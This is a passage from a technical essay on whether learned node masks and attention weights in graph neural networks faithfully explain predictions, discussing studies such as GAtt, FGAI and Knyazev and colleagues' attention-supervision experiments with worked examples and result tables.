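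Direction matters as well as length. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score of a class from a sum readout. If $g_v$ is the final state of node v before its own mask multiplies it, and w is the classifier's weight vector for the class, the score is

$$w \cdot h_G = \sum_v m_v^{(K)}\,(w \cdot g_v)$$

plus a constant. If w is (1, 0), a node with a mask of 0.9 and the vector (0, 5) contributes nothing, while a node with a mask of 0.2 and the vector (3, 0) contributes 0.6. A third node with a mask of 0.9 and the vector (−2, 0) would lower the score by 1.8. (ReLU rules out negative states in the soft-mask network, but w can have negative entries, with the same effect.) A mask is never negative, so its colour cannot show whether a node counts for or against the predicted class.

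### Following edge attention through the computation tree

Researchers have tested the effect of paths more thoroughly for edge attention than for node weights. The idea that attention explains predictions was already disputed. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) reports that Jain and Wallace, who studied language models, often found no correlation between attention weights and importance scores computed from gradients. Shin and colleagues argue that in graph neural networks the problem is the usual way of reading the weights, which averages them over layers and ignores the computation tree.

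Their method, GAtt, gives each edge a score for one target node. For a network with K layers, let $A^{(k)}_{ji}$ be the share of node j's input that comes from node i in layer k. The score of the edge from i to j for target v is

$$\phi_{i \to j}^{v} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[A^{(K)} A^{(K-1)} \cdots A^{(k+1)}\big]_{vj}\; A^{(k)}_{ji}$$

The second factor is the edge's weight in layer k. The matrix product sums over all paths from j to v through the remaining layers, with the shares multiplied along each path. No layers remain after the last one, so there the product is 1 if j is the target and 0 otherwise.

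For the edge in the earlier two-layer example, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475. The 0.25 that multiplies the first-layer weight of 0.9 is the share that the target node gives its own previous state.

A related method scores pairs of nodes instead of edges. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, multiply the attention matrices of successive layers in graph transformers. In a two-layer network, the entry of $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ for nodes i and k is a sum over intermediate nodes, where each term is i's attention weight on the intermediate node times that node's weight on k. El and colleagues found that the weights of the two layers correlated only weakly, and concluded that averaging over layers may not be enough. However, each layer also adds a node's previous state to what it receives from other nodes,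 and the product omits every path that uses this shortcut.

Both methods correct only for the position of a weight and the weights that follow it, so neither takes vector lengths into account.

### How well the composed weights predict changes

Shin and colleagues tested GAtt by weakening one edge at a time. They picked 100 target nodes at random and, for each edge that could affect a target, set the attention score to zero before the network converted scores into shares. They recorded how far the network's confidence in its original prediction fell and whether the predicted class changed. Removing the edge outright would have been simpler but could have produced graphs unlike the training data.

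The table shows results for Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to predict each paper's topic. *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* proposed the GATv2 variant so that different receiving nodes can rank the same neighbours differently. Both networks have two layers. Weakening some edges changes the predicted class, and the last two columns give the probability that one of these edges has a higher score than an edge that can be weakened without changing the class. Random scores would give 0.5.

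| Edge score | Correlation with fall in confidence, standard network | Same, GATv2 | Detecting changed predictions, standard network | Same, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Average over layers | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

For the standard network, the weights are much more informative when GAtt combines them the way the network does than when we average them across layers. Shin and colleagues found this on all seven datasets they tried, with both two and three layers. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 for GAtt and from 0.05 to 0.37 for the layer averages.

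For GATv2, the correlations are weak even with the correct combination, ranging from 0.03 to 0.27 across the same collections. On Cora, the two-layer GATv2 classifies 83% of the test papers correctly, compared with 82% for the standard network, so poor training does not explain its weak correlation there. Both variants of a third architecture, SuperGAT, also have low correlations on Cora, between 0.12 and 0.17. Following the paths correctly therefore does not always make attention weights informative about the size of an effect.

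Shin and colleagues suggest that the standard network benefits from its fixed ranking of neighbours, a limitation that may make its weights more predictable. If so, its attention is easier to interpret because it is less flexible. They did not test this explanation separately.

The test may also be partly responsible, because it sets an edge's score to zero, and scores can be negative. Suppose a node has four incoming edges, each with a score of −2. Each edge has a share of 0.25, but if we set one score to zero, that edge's share rises to 0.71, so the test strengthens the edge instead of weakening it. In the standard network, the last step of the scoring function shrinks negative scores, typically to a fifth of their size, so −2 becomes −0.4 and the share rises only to 0.33. GATv2 applies that step earlier, so its final scores can be strongly negative. How often the test strengthens an edge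 depends on the trained scores, which Shin and colleagues don't report.

The last two columns look much better for GATv2, but part of the improvement may come from the shape of the computation tree. If every node in a two-layer network divides its attention equally among four inputs, including itself, an edge from a neighbour to the target scores 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.31. An edge that ends one step short of the target scores 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06. The nearer edge gets five times the score before the network has learned anything, and nearer edges are also more likely to change the prediction.

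Shin and colleagues tested the two parts of their formula by removing each in turn. When they added up an edge's weights over all its positions in the tree without multiplying by the later weights, the correlation for the standard network on Cora was still 0.77 with two layers and 0.64 with three. Counting every occurrence of an edge in the tree therefore accounts for much of the gain over layer averages. Multiplying by the later weights matters more in deeper networks. On Pubmed, another citation network, it doubles the correlation with three layers from 0.42 to 0.85. The study did not compare GAtt with a tree of equal weights, which would have isolated the value of the learned attention.

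Attention weights are harder to interpret when a model uses several sets of them in parallel. Shin and colleagues averaged the sets in each layer, and with three layers on Pubmed, GAtt's correlation fell from 0.85 with one set to 0.60 with eight. The multi-channel soft-mask networks of Yang and colleagues have at least 32 masks per node, so averaging them for a picture could lose even more information.

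### Known explanations and whole graphs

Two synthetic collections allow a check against a known answer. In Infection, some nodes of a random graph carry an infection, and the network has to predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node. The correct explanation is the path from that infected node to the target. In BA-Shapes, 80 small house-shaped groups of nodes hang from a larger random graph, and the network has to predict where in a house a node belongs, if anywhere. The correct explanation is the edges of the house. The scores below use the same scale as before, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of correct edges above the others:

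| | Infection, standard network | Infection, GATv2 | BA-Shapes, standard network | BA-Shapes, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.998 | 0.863 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Average over layers | 0.879 | 0.472 | 0.798 | 0.788 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.927 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.932 |

The Infection results are more convincing than the BA-Shapes results. In Infection, a target has many nearby edges that do not lead to the infected node, so closeness alone cannot identify the right path. In BA-Shapes, the edges of the house are close to the target anyway, and Shin and colleagues observe that GAtt gives higher scores to the nearest edges even within a house.

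An explanation that matches the known answer may still not be faithful, because the network may solve the task in an unexpected way. But GATv2 learned the Infection task better than the standard network, classifying 99.9% of the test nodes correctly compared with 92.7%, and GAtt still recovered the correct paths less well from its weights.

Soft-mask pictures concern predictions about whole graphs, for which the evidence for GAtt is more limited. Shin and colleagues trained a three-layer standard attention network with a sum readout and, to match the readout, added up each edge's scores over all target nodes. On molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, GAtt detected changed predictions with a score of 0.87, while the layer average scored 0.47, slightly worse than random scores. On hospital contact networks, where the task is to tell doctors from nurses, GAtt scored only 0.60 and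 the layer average 0.57.

The path sum for soft masks earlier in this section has the same structure as GAtt but uses mask factors instead of attention shares. Yang and colleagues do not compute this sum or test whether it predicts changes in the output. The results for edge attention suggest that the sum would improve on the pictures, but not that it would always work.

### Training weights to be easier to read

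Another approach is to change the network so that a large weight does mean that the node matters to the output. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried this with teams of simulated robots. The robots are the nodes of a graph and exchange messages along its edges. Each robot runs the same network, which contains one GATv2 layer, and uses the messages it receives to choose its next move.

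Kailas and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalises *entropy*, a measure of how evenly each robot spreads its attention:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

The entropy is 1.39 if a model gives each of four nodes a weight of 0.25, and 0.17 if it gives one node 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The constant λ sets the strength of the entropy penalty.

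They tested three tasks (reaching assigned positions, crossing a narrow passage in formation and finding a landmark) with teams of three, four and five robots. For each task, they compared the attention weights with explanations from GNNExplainer and GraphMask, two methods that fit a mask to the trained network. An explanation was good if the robots behaved the same when the network received only the highlighted edges, and differently when it received only the rest. GNNExplainer tended to do best on this combined measure when the network was trained without the penalty. When the penalty was added, the attention weights gave the most faithful explanations across all tasks and team sizes, and the robots performed about as well as they did without it.

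Some of this improvement follows almost directly from the penalty. If a robot takes 97% of its input from one teammate, keeping only that teammate's message is bound to reproduce most of the computation. The penalty improves the explanation by making the computation simpler. This helps someone who wants a readable network, but it also means that the result is not evidence about weights in networks trained without such a penalty, including the one in the Reddit pictures.

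The setting also avoids the main difficulty because the network has only one attention layer. There are no weights to multiply across layers, and a message reaches the receiving robot's decision without first passing through other robots. Kailas and colleagues also ran the trained networks on larger teams than they had trained on. The attention weights' advantage over GNNExplainer shrank as the difference in size grew, and GNNExplainer caught up.

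*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports similar evidence for a model that is designed to be interpretable and also learns sparse weights on neighbours. (In a hypergraph, one edge can join more than two nodes.) On the collection NTU2012, removing the neighbour with the largest weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random neighbour. For the ten neighbours with the largest weights, the ratio was 3.0, because a few neighbours already account for most of the effect. The effect was weaker but still significant on another collection, Pokec.

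The entropy penalty could not be applied directly to soft masks, because it relies on weights that sum to 1, so that when attention becomes sparser, the weight one neighbour loses goes to another. A penalty on the size of soft masks could push all of them towards zero, and strong penalties of this kind were associated with misleading selections in the self-explaining networks of Azzolin and colleagues. In a network with several layers, even sparse masks would have to be multiplied along paths before they could be interpreted as influence.

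## Can different weight patterns stand for the same computation?

The third premise, that one computation has one weight pattern, conflicts with Lemma 3.1, which Yang and colleagues prove themselves. Under this lemma, suitable masks make the network compute on a chosen subgraph as if the rest of the graph did not exist. The simplest masks are 1 inside the subgraph and 0 outside it, but the lemma requires much less, and Yang and colleagues point out that the masks for a given subgraph are not unique.

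### Masks that make no difference

In the general form of the lemma, nodes in the chosen set S have a mask of 1 in every layer. Nodes outside S with a neighbour in S need a mask of 0 only in the odd layers (1, 3, 5 and so on). All other masks can take any value.

A bordering node can have any mask in layer 2 because layer 1 has set its state to zero, leaving it nothing to send. It may receive messages in layer 2, but its mask of 0 in layer 3 stops them from returning to S. If a sum readout follows, every node outside S also needs a mask of 0 in the last layer so it adds nothing to the sum.

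Take the path a–b–c–d–e with features 1 to 5, plain addition and three layers, and let S be {a, b, c}. Node d borders S and node e does not. Here are two mask patterns that satisfy the conditions:

| | a | b | c | d | e | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pattern 1:** masks, all layers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| States, layer 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| States, layer 2 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
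| States, layer 3 | 23 | 34 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| **Pattern 2:** masks, layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| States, layer 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 19 |
| Masks, layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| States, layer 2 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 49 |
| Masks, layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| States, layer 3 | 23 | 34 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 82 |

The readout is 82 with both patterns, and a, b and c have the same states in every layer. In the second pattern, e has a weight of 1 in two of the three layers, but the readout would still be 82 if e's feature were 5,000 instead of 5. Node d's weight goes from 0 in layer 1 to 1 in layer 2, much like the root part of the Reddit graphs. Its feature never reaches the output either, though someone looking at the picture would probably conclude that the network started using d in layer 2.

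This freedom depends on the readout and on how much of the graph the network uses. If the readout concatenates the sums from all layers, the two patterns give (14, 34, 82) and (19, 49, 82), so the extra masks change the result. The Reddit pictures come from a network whose readout uses only the last layer. If the network uses every node, S is the whole graph and the lemma leaves no mask free.

Training can't settle the value of a free mask, because changing the mask doesn't change the prediction error and so produces no gradient. The mask generator applies the same function to all nodes, so the free mask takes whatever value that function gives. Node e might be dark only because it resembles a node that matters in some other graph. (In a trained network this is approximate. Masks never reach exactly 0, and a free mask can still affect later masks through the generator.)

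### The scale of a layer's masks

A second ambiguity remains even if the network uses every node. Split the matrix W into a block A for the node's own state and a block B for its neighbours' states. The soft-mask layer is then

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( m_v\, A\, h_v^{(k-1)} + m_v \sum_{u \in N(v)} m_u\, B\, h_u^{(k-1)} \Big)$$

If we multiply every mask in the layer by a constant c, the first term contains one mask and grows by c, while the second contains two and grows by c². Replacing A with A/c and B with B/c² cancels both changes:

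$$(c\,m_v)\,\frac{A}{c}\,h_v + (c\,m_v)\sum_u (c\,m_u)\,\frac{B}{c^2}\,h_u \;=\; m_v A h_v + m_v \sum_u m_u B h_u$$

The node states are then the same for every node in every graph. For example, if two linked nodes have features 1 and 2 and masks 0.8 and 0.4, with A = B = 1, their new states are 0.8 × (1 + 0.4 × 2) = 1.44 and 0.4 × (2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.12. If both masks are divided by four, to 0.2 and 0.1, with A = 4 and B = 16, the states are still 0.2 × (4 + 16 × 0.1 × 2) = 1.44 and 0.1 × (8 + 16 × 0.2 × 1) = 1.12. A picture that shades nodes by their mask values would be much paler for the second network, even though the computation is the same.

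The generator has to supply the smaller masks, and the multilayer perceptron at its end can approximate the rescaled function. For masks that are already small, subtracting a constant before the sigmoid rescales them almost exactly. The next layer's generator takes each state multiplied by its previous mask, so its first matrices must also be divided by c.

Training may still push the masks toward one scale. For instance, a penalty on large parameters would favour larger masks, because smaller masks need larger matrices. But Yang and colleagues don't list such a penalty among their settings, and even with one, the resulting scale would not be evidence about the graph.

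Each layer has its own matrix and therefore its own c, so a weight of 0.6 in layer 3 does not necessarily indicate heavier use of a node than a weight of 0.3 in layer 1. The same goes for weights from two separately trained networks. On Reddit, weight differences become smaller in later layers. Overlapping neighbourhoods may well be the reason, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but a change of scale could produce the same pattern. In the example, such a change shrinks the gap between the two masks from 0.4 to 0.1 without changing the computation.

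The rescaling preserves the ratios between weights within a layer, and therefore their ranking. In both versions, one node has twice the weight of the other. We can therefore still say of the Reddit results that, relative to the leaf part, the root part has very little weight in layer 1 and more in later layers. We can also compare colours in the same layer between graphs if they come from the same trained network and use the same colour scale, because the network uses the same matrix for all graphs.

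But a ranking is informative only for masks that affect the output. Node e's mask, for example, could be higher or lower than any other without changing the output. A ranking of masks also doesn't show which nodes have more influence because, as the previous section explained, the states differ in length and direction, and later masks multiply earlier ones.

In the multi-channel version, every channel has its own free scale, so a picture of averaged channels would not even have a reliable ranking of the nodes. Suppose one node has masks of 0.8 and 0.2 in two channels, and another has 0.3 and 0.6. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.45. If we halve the masks in the first channel and adjust the matrix to compensate, the averages become 0.3 and 0.375. The second node now ranks higher, although the network still computes the same thing.

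### The dispute over attention in language models

Researchers who study language models had a similar argument about attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that turn each word of a text into a vector, give each vector an attention weight and classify the weighted sum. Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector also contains information about the other words.

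They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. For each text, they shuffled the trained weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for *adversarial* weights, as different as possible from the trained ones, that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They kept the word vectors fixed in both tests.

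Changing the attention weights often barely changed the output. In one negative movie review, the trained network put most of its attention on the word "waste". Adversarial weights put it on "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review was still 0.01. Shuffling the review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. An exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital records, where changing the attention changed positive predictions considerably, probably because a few words in the record are strong evidence of diabetes.

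Jain and Wallace also compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the change in the output when the word is left out. On the classification tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47 for the BiLSTM, and between 0.65 and 0.81 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. They suspect that the correlation is lower for the BiLSTM because its attention applies to vectors that mix information from many words, while the heat-map assigns the weight to a single word.

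Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the experiments with alternative weights. They had two main objections:

- The network computes its attention with a component that it trained together with everything else. Replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any trained network would produce the replacements.
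- The existence of another explanation does not make the first one wrong. The classifier in these tasks reduces a whole text to one number, and an average movie review has 179 words, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same result.

They therefore trained complete alternative networks. The training objective rewarded predictions close to the original network's and attention far from the original's, with a constant λ balancing the two. A single set of parameters had to work for all texts. To test whether the resulting attention was still useful, they used it to weight the words in a simple model that processes each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores (which combine precision and recall and are at most 1) for two medical tasks and two sentiment tasks. The alternative networks shown were trained with λ = 0.001.

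| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Same network, equal attention to all words | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Alternative network | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Distance between the two networks' attention (maximum 0.69) | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Simple model with the original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
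| Simple model with the alternative attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Simple model with equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |

On the long reviews, the alternative network is as accurate as the original, though its attention is almost as different as possible. But the simple model does worse with the alternative network's attention than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original attention captures something real about which words matter. The diabetes result is weaker support for this, because the alternative network had already lost accuracy. With a smaller λ, its F1 score stayed at 0.775 and the distance was still 0.409.

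They also found that attention made little difference on two collections of news articles. Making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so they dropped both collections as unsuitable for testing whether attention explains anything.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations and that the attention component might never produce their adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions, which should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account. They differ mostly over what an explanation has to do. Premise 3 requires a single faithful account because it treats the order of the weights as evidence that the model computes its prediction one way rather than another.

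### What carries over to soft masks

With a linear classifier, the score of a class is one number. A Reddit graph of 430 nodes has 430 masks in the last layer, so fixing that score typically leaves 429 directions in which the masks can vary. We should therefore expect that, for almost any graph, very different last-layer masks can give the same output.

The objection about trained components also applies here, since soft masks come from a trained generator. Editing the masks of one graph by hand doesn't show that a generator could produce such masks for all graphs. The rescaled network above meets this objection because it has its own parameters, works for all graphs and has the same node states as the original at every step. This is stronger evidence than anything in the language-model experiments, where only the outputs match and the two networks may have reached them in different ways.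 Attention weights don't have this particular ambiguity, because they must sum to 1.

Jain and Wallace's explanation for the low correlations also fits soft masks after the first layer, which multiply states that already mix many nodes.

### When a small change to the graph changes the weights

If a weight pattern describes how a network works, it presumably shouldn't depend on irrelevant details of the input. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this for edge attention in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*. They trained networks to classify nodes, attached new edges and neighbours to a few randomly chosen nodes, and compared the attention weights and predictions before and after.

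Their remedy, called FGAI, replaces the attention weights with new ones that should meet four conditions:

1. The neighbours with the largest weights are mostly the same as under the original attention.
2. They stay the same when the weights change slightly.
3. The predictions are close to those of the original network.
4. The predictions also stay close when the weights change slightly.

Training alternates between searching for the small change in the weights that does the most damage and adjusting the weights to withstand it. These are the F1 scores on Amazon-Photo, a network of 7,650 products:

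| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention network | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Standard attention network with FGAI | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GATv2 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| GATv2 with FGAI | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Graph transformer | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Graph transformer with FGAI | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Hu and colleagues also deleted up to half of the edges, starting with either the highest or the lowest attention weights. On the original graph, deleting high-weight edges hurt the predictions more, as expected. On the changed graph, deleting low-weight edges from the standard network and GATv2 improved the predictions, possibly because many of the added edges had low weights but still did harm. The paper doesn't report where the added edges ranked by weight. With FGAI, deleting high-weight edges hurt the predictions more on both graphs.

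These results are limited evidence about premise 3. When a network's F1 score falls from 0.82 to 0.24, its computation has changed a great deal, and a faithful explanation should change with it. The instability is a serious fault in the network, but it doesn't show that the attention misrepresents what the network does. Stability isn't enough for faithfulness either, because a method that always highlighted the same neighbours would be stable whether or not the network used them.

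FGAI's fourth condition trains the network to make nearly the same prediction under slightly different weights, so the exact weights matter less to the output than before. This helps protect against tampering, but it makes the weights a less specific explanation. The first condition copies the top neighbours from the original attention, so any mistakes in that ranking carry over to FGAI.

### Interchangeable nodes

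Summarising weights can introduce ambiguity even when the weights are unambiguous. Many graphs are symmetric, meaning we can swap some of their nodes and get the same graph back. A message-passing network must treat such nodes identically, like the two ends of the unlabelled path. But explanations often list only the k edges with the highest scores, and a list can include one of two edges with equal scores and leave out the other.

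Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) found in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* that 93.4% of the molecules in Mutagenicity have an automorphism, a swap of nodes that leaves the graph unchanged. Mutagenicity is a collection of 4,337 molecules that is widely used to test explanations.

Xu, Tao and Tan looked more closely at the 25 molecules in a smaller collection, MUTAG, that have two interchangeable nitro groups. A gradient-based method called Integrated Gradients gave both groups the same total score. Yet in 6 of the 25 molecules, the top ten edges included only one of the groups. Which group appeared depended on the order in which the program stored the edges. In all six cases, they confirmed that swapping the groups in the explanation did not change the network's output. With so few molecules, the true rate could be from about 12% to 43%.

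GNNExplainer can also give different scores to equivalent parts of a graph. In one molecule, it gave one nitro group a score of 3.5 and the other 1.2, although the network's outputs for the two corresponding subgraphs were identical. In this case, a mask favouring either group is compatible with the same network and prediction.

Xu, Tao and Tan prove that an explanation may have to give up one of three properties: being a single subgraph, being as small as possible, or treating interchangeable parts alike. They recommend giving up minimal size and reporting all interchangeable edges together. On MUTAG, this added 0.43 edges to the average explanation.

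Repeating an explanation is a poor test of whether it is unique. If a program always breaks ties between edges by storage order, every run gives the same explanation, so the stability score is 1. In one example, choosing among the tied edges at random lowers the score to 0.80, although the explanations are equally good.

A soft-mask picture avoids this problem as long as it shows every node, because interchangeable nodes get the same colour. The problem returns if we reduce the picture to a list of the most important nodes. If 100 users are linked only to the same central user and share the highest mask value, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the top ten.

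However, two nodes can have equal soft masks and still affect the output differently, because a soft mask depends only on the information a node has received. In 45% of the MUTAG molecules, Xu, Tao and Tan found pairs of nodes that the network could not distinguish even though no symmetry relates them. Integrated Gradients gave equal scores to only 20% of these pairs, because a gradient also depends on the paths from a node to the output.

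### Running a network on its own explanation

A trained network can also produce two weight patterns for what should be the same evidence. In the earlier experiments, edge scores changed when the network ran again on its own explanation. If the first scores had identified the evidence correctly, we would expect the second scores to agree with them.

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* proposes that only some scores change because training gives some edges a stable signal to score high and others a stable signal to score low. The remaining edges get no signal, so their scores depend on what surrounds them. These scores resemble the free masks of Lemma 3.1, whose values training also does not determine, though the paper does not make that connection.

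The paper uses the disagreement to correct the scores. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are an edge's first and second scores, the corrected score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\,m_1\big)$$

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.4 gets a corrected score of 0.45. An edge that goes from 0.80 to 0.78 gets 0.784 and now ranks above it.

The paper tested this on four types of network and four datasets, three of them of molecules. In all 16 combinations, the corrected scores matched the known or annotated explanations better than the uncorrected scores did. The largest gain was for a graph attention network on molecules labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring, where the probability of ranking a correct edge above an incorrect one rose from 83.5% to 87.4%. The correction needs one extra pass through the network and adds about 4–6%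 to the computation.

The evidence on faithfulness is more mixed. The paper measured how often the prediction changed when the network received only the explanation. For the attention network, the corrected scores lowered this rate from 2.1% to 1.2% on the benzene molecules but raised it from 0.4% to 1.2% on Mutagenicity. The paper suggests that the corrected graphs may be unlike those the network trained on.

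Disagreement between the two passes is a reason to distrust a weight, but a weight can also be wrong when they agree. In the two-node example in which b's signal determined a's mask, b's own mask was practically zero whatever b's signal was, so b would still look irrelevant after rerunning the network.

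## Do learned weights settle on the parts that the task requires?

The fourth premise is that training puts weight on the parts of the graph that the task requires. The Reddit pictures can't test this, because nobody knows which users a network needs to consider to classify a thread. In 2019, Knyazev and colleagues tested it on tasks simple enough that they could work out the correct weights in advance.

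### Three tasks with known weights

| Task | Correct weight of a node | Training graphs | Harder test graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the green nodes among red, green and blue ones | 1 / (number of green nodes) if green, otherwise 0 | up to 25 nodes | up to 200 nodes, with old or new colours |
| Count the triangles | $T_i / \sum_j T_j$ | up to 25 nodes | up to 100 nodes |
| Recognise a handwritten digit from at most 75 superpixels | an equal share for each patch that is not black, otherwise 0 | clean images | images with grey or coloured noise |

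Here $T_i$ is the number of triangles that contain node i. If the triangles a–b–c and b–c–d share the edge b–c, then a, b, c and d are in 1, 2, 2 and 1 triangles, so their correct weights are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6.

Knyazev and colleagues scored the learned weights by AUC (area under the curve), which Shin and colleagues also used for edges. The AUC is the chance that a relevant node gets a higher weight than an irrelevant one. It is given here as a percentage, so guessing scores 50. The AUC depends only on the order of the weights, not their size, so even nearly uniform weights can score 100.

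They trained attention in two main ways. *Unsupervised* attention learns only from errors in the final answer, like the masks in the soft-mask network. *Supervised* attention is also penalised when its weights differ from the correct ones. In both cases the network then removed nodes, either keeping a fixed share (top-k) or dropping all those with weights below a threshold. The table shows percentage accuracy on colour counting for versions of GIN, the sum-based network of Xu and colleagues. The AUC covers all three test sets together.

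| | Ordinary graphs | Larger graphs | Larger, new colours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 96 ± 10 | 71 ± 22 | 26 ± 11 | – |
| Unsupervised, top-k | 99.6 | 17 ± 4 | 9 ± 3 | 75 ± 6 |
| Unsupervised, threshold | 94 ± 18 | 13 ± 7 | 11 ± 6 | 72 ± 15 |
| Supervised, top-k | 87 ± 1 | 39 ± 18 | 28 ± 8 | 99.9 |
| Supervised, threshold | 100 | 96 ± 9 | 89 ± 18 | 99.8 |

The unsupervised top-k network was almost always right on ordinary graphs, even though its weights ranked the irrelevant node above the relevant one in about a quarter of such pairs. Its accuracy on those graphs did not reveal this problem, but on larger graphs its accuracy fell to 17%, far below the 71% of the network without attention.

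With supervision and a threshold, the network still scored 96% on larger graphs. The supervised top-k network scored only 39% on larger graphs, even though it ranked the nodes almost perfectly. A likely cause is that top-k keeps a fixed share of the nodes. If ten nodes are green, keeping only those means keeping 40% of a 25-node graph but 5% of a 200-node graph.

Accuracy and weights are even less closely linked on the digit images. Knyazev and colleagues tested ChebyNet, a network that also averages over more distant neighbours, with unsupervised top-k attention. Its accuracy on clean images was 92.9 ± 4%, while its attention AUC was 52 ± 37. With so large a spread, some of the trained networks must have ranked most of the digit above the background and others the reverse. The same network without attention was more accurate, at 97.4%.

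Triangle counting is more favourable to the premise, because better weights went with better answers even on ordinary graphs. However, training on the answers alone did not find the correct weights. ChebyGIN, a stronger relative of GIN, reached 64% accuracy with unsupervised top-k attention (AUC 76) and 83% with supervised attention (AUC 97). It reached 99.8% when Knyazev and colleagues supplied the correct weights directly.

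### Luck at the start of training

To find out why the same network ends up with such different weights, Knyazev and colleagues trained networks on colour counting 100 times from random starting points. Attention in this task has only three parameters, one for each colour, and a node's score is the parameter for its colour. The best direction for these parameters is (0, 1, 0), which favours green.

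Networks that started close to this direction tended to learn good attention, while those that started far from it kept attending to the wrong nodes even when they trained for longer. Accuracy over all test graphs came close to 100% only when attention was almost perfect. It was already considerably lower at an attention AUC of 99, perhaps because including even one extra node makes a count wrong.

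Knyazev and colleagues call a start good if the cosine of the angle between the initial direction and the best one is above 0.5. A random start is good with a probability of one in four for three colours, but only about one in fifty for 16. In their experiments with more input features, the AUC of the attention was mostly between 60 and 80, and attention of that quality made little difference or did harm.

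They explain the lack of recovery by a feedback loop. If a node's vector X depends on parameters w, and attention multiplies it by α to give Z = αX, then for a given α

$$\frac{\partial Z}{\partial w} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial X}{\partial w}$$

A node with a weight of 0.01 has a ninetieth of the effect on w that it would have with a weight of 0.9. If the network starts with high weights on red nodes, the rest of the network learns mainly from those nodes and becomes better at using them, so training shifts attention to green nodes less strongly. Supervision stops the initial weights from reinforcing themselves in this way. Supervised networks reached perfect accuracy from every starting point, though some took longer.

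The soft-mask layer has the same factor, because its mask multiplies a node's finished state and therefore also the gradient that reaches the matrix W through that state. The starting masks may favour or disfavour hubs by chance, because the generator sums over neighbours. If a hub has 100 neighbours with the same degree, it receives the same vector 100 times, and the random initial parameters determine whether this large sum produces a high or low mask. Training could correct the initial mask or build on it, and we would need pictures from several training runs to tell which.

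A more flexible attention subnetwork can help. This is a point in favour of the soft-mask network, whose generator is more flexible than a single projection. When Knyazev and colleagues added a hidden layer to ChebyNet's threshold attention, the AUC on the digits rose from 78 ± 31 to 92 ± 1. On colour counting it rose from 67 ± 31 to 91 ± 21, but accuracy on larger graphs was still only 24%.

### Removing nodes instead of reading weights

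Knyazev and colleagues also measured importance without any attention. They trained a network that used all nodes equally, removed one node at a time and recorded how much the output changed. If y is the output for the full graph and $y_i$ the output without node i, the node's importance is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{|y_i - y|}{\sum_j |y_j - y|}$$

For a network that counts green nodes perfectly, this formula gives the correct weights, because removing a green node changes the count by 1 and removing any other node leaves it the same. The same holds for counting triangles, because removing node i destroys $T_i$ of them.

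On colour counting, the importance scores from a GIN without attention had an AUC of 99.2, compared with 75 for the learned top-k weights. The GIN had therefore learned which nodes mattered, even though it had no node weights to visualise.

Removal did less well on the other tasks, with an AUC of 77 for triangles and 71 for digits. GIN counted triangles correctly in only half of the ordinary graphs, so its importance scores could hardly match those of a perfect counter. Removing one patch rarely makes a digit unrecognisable, so it may barely change the output.

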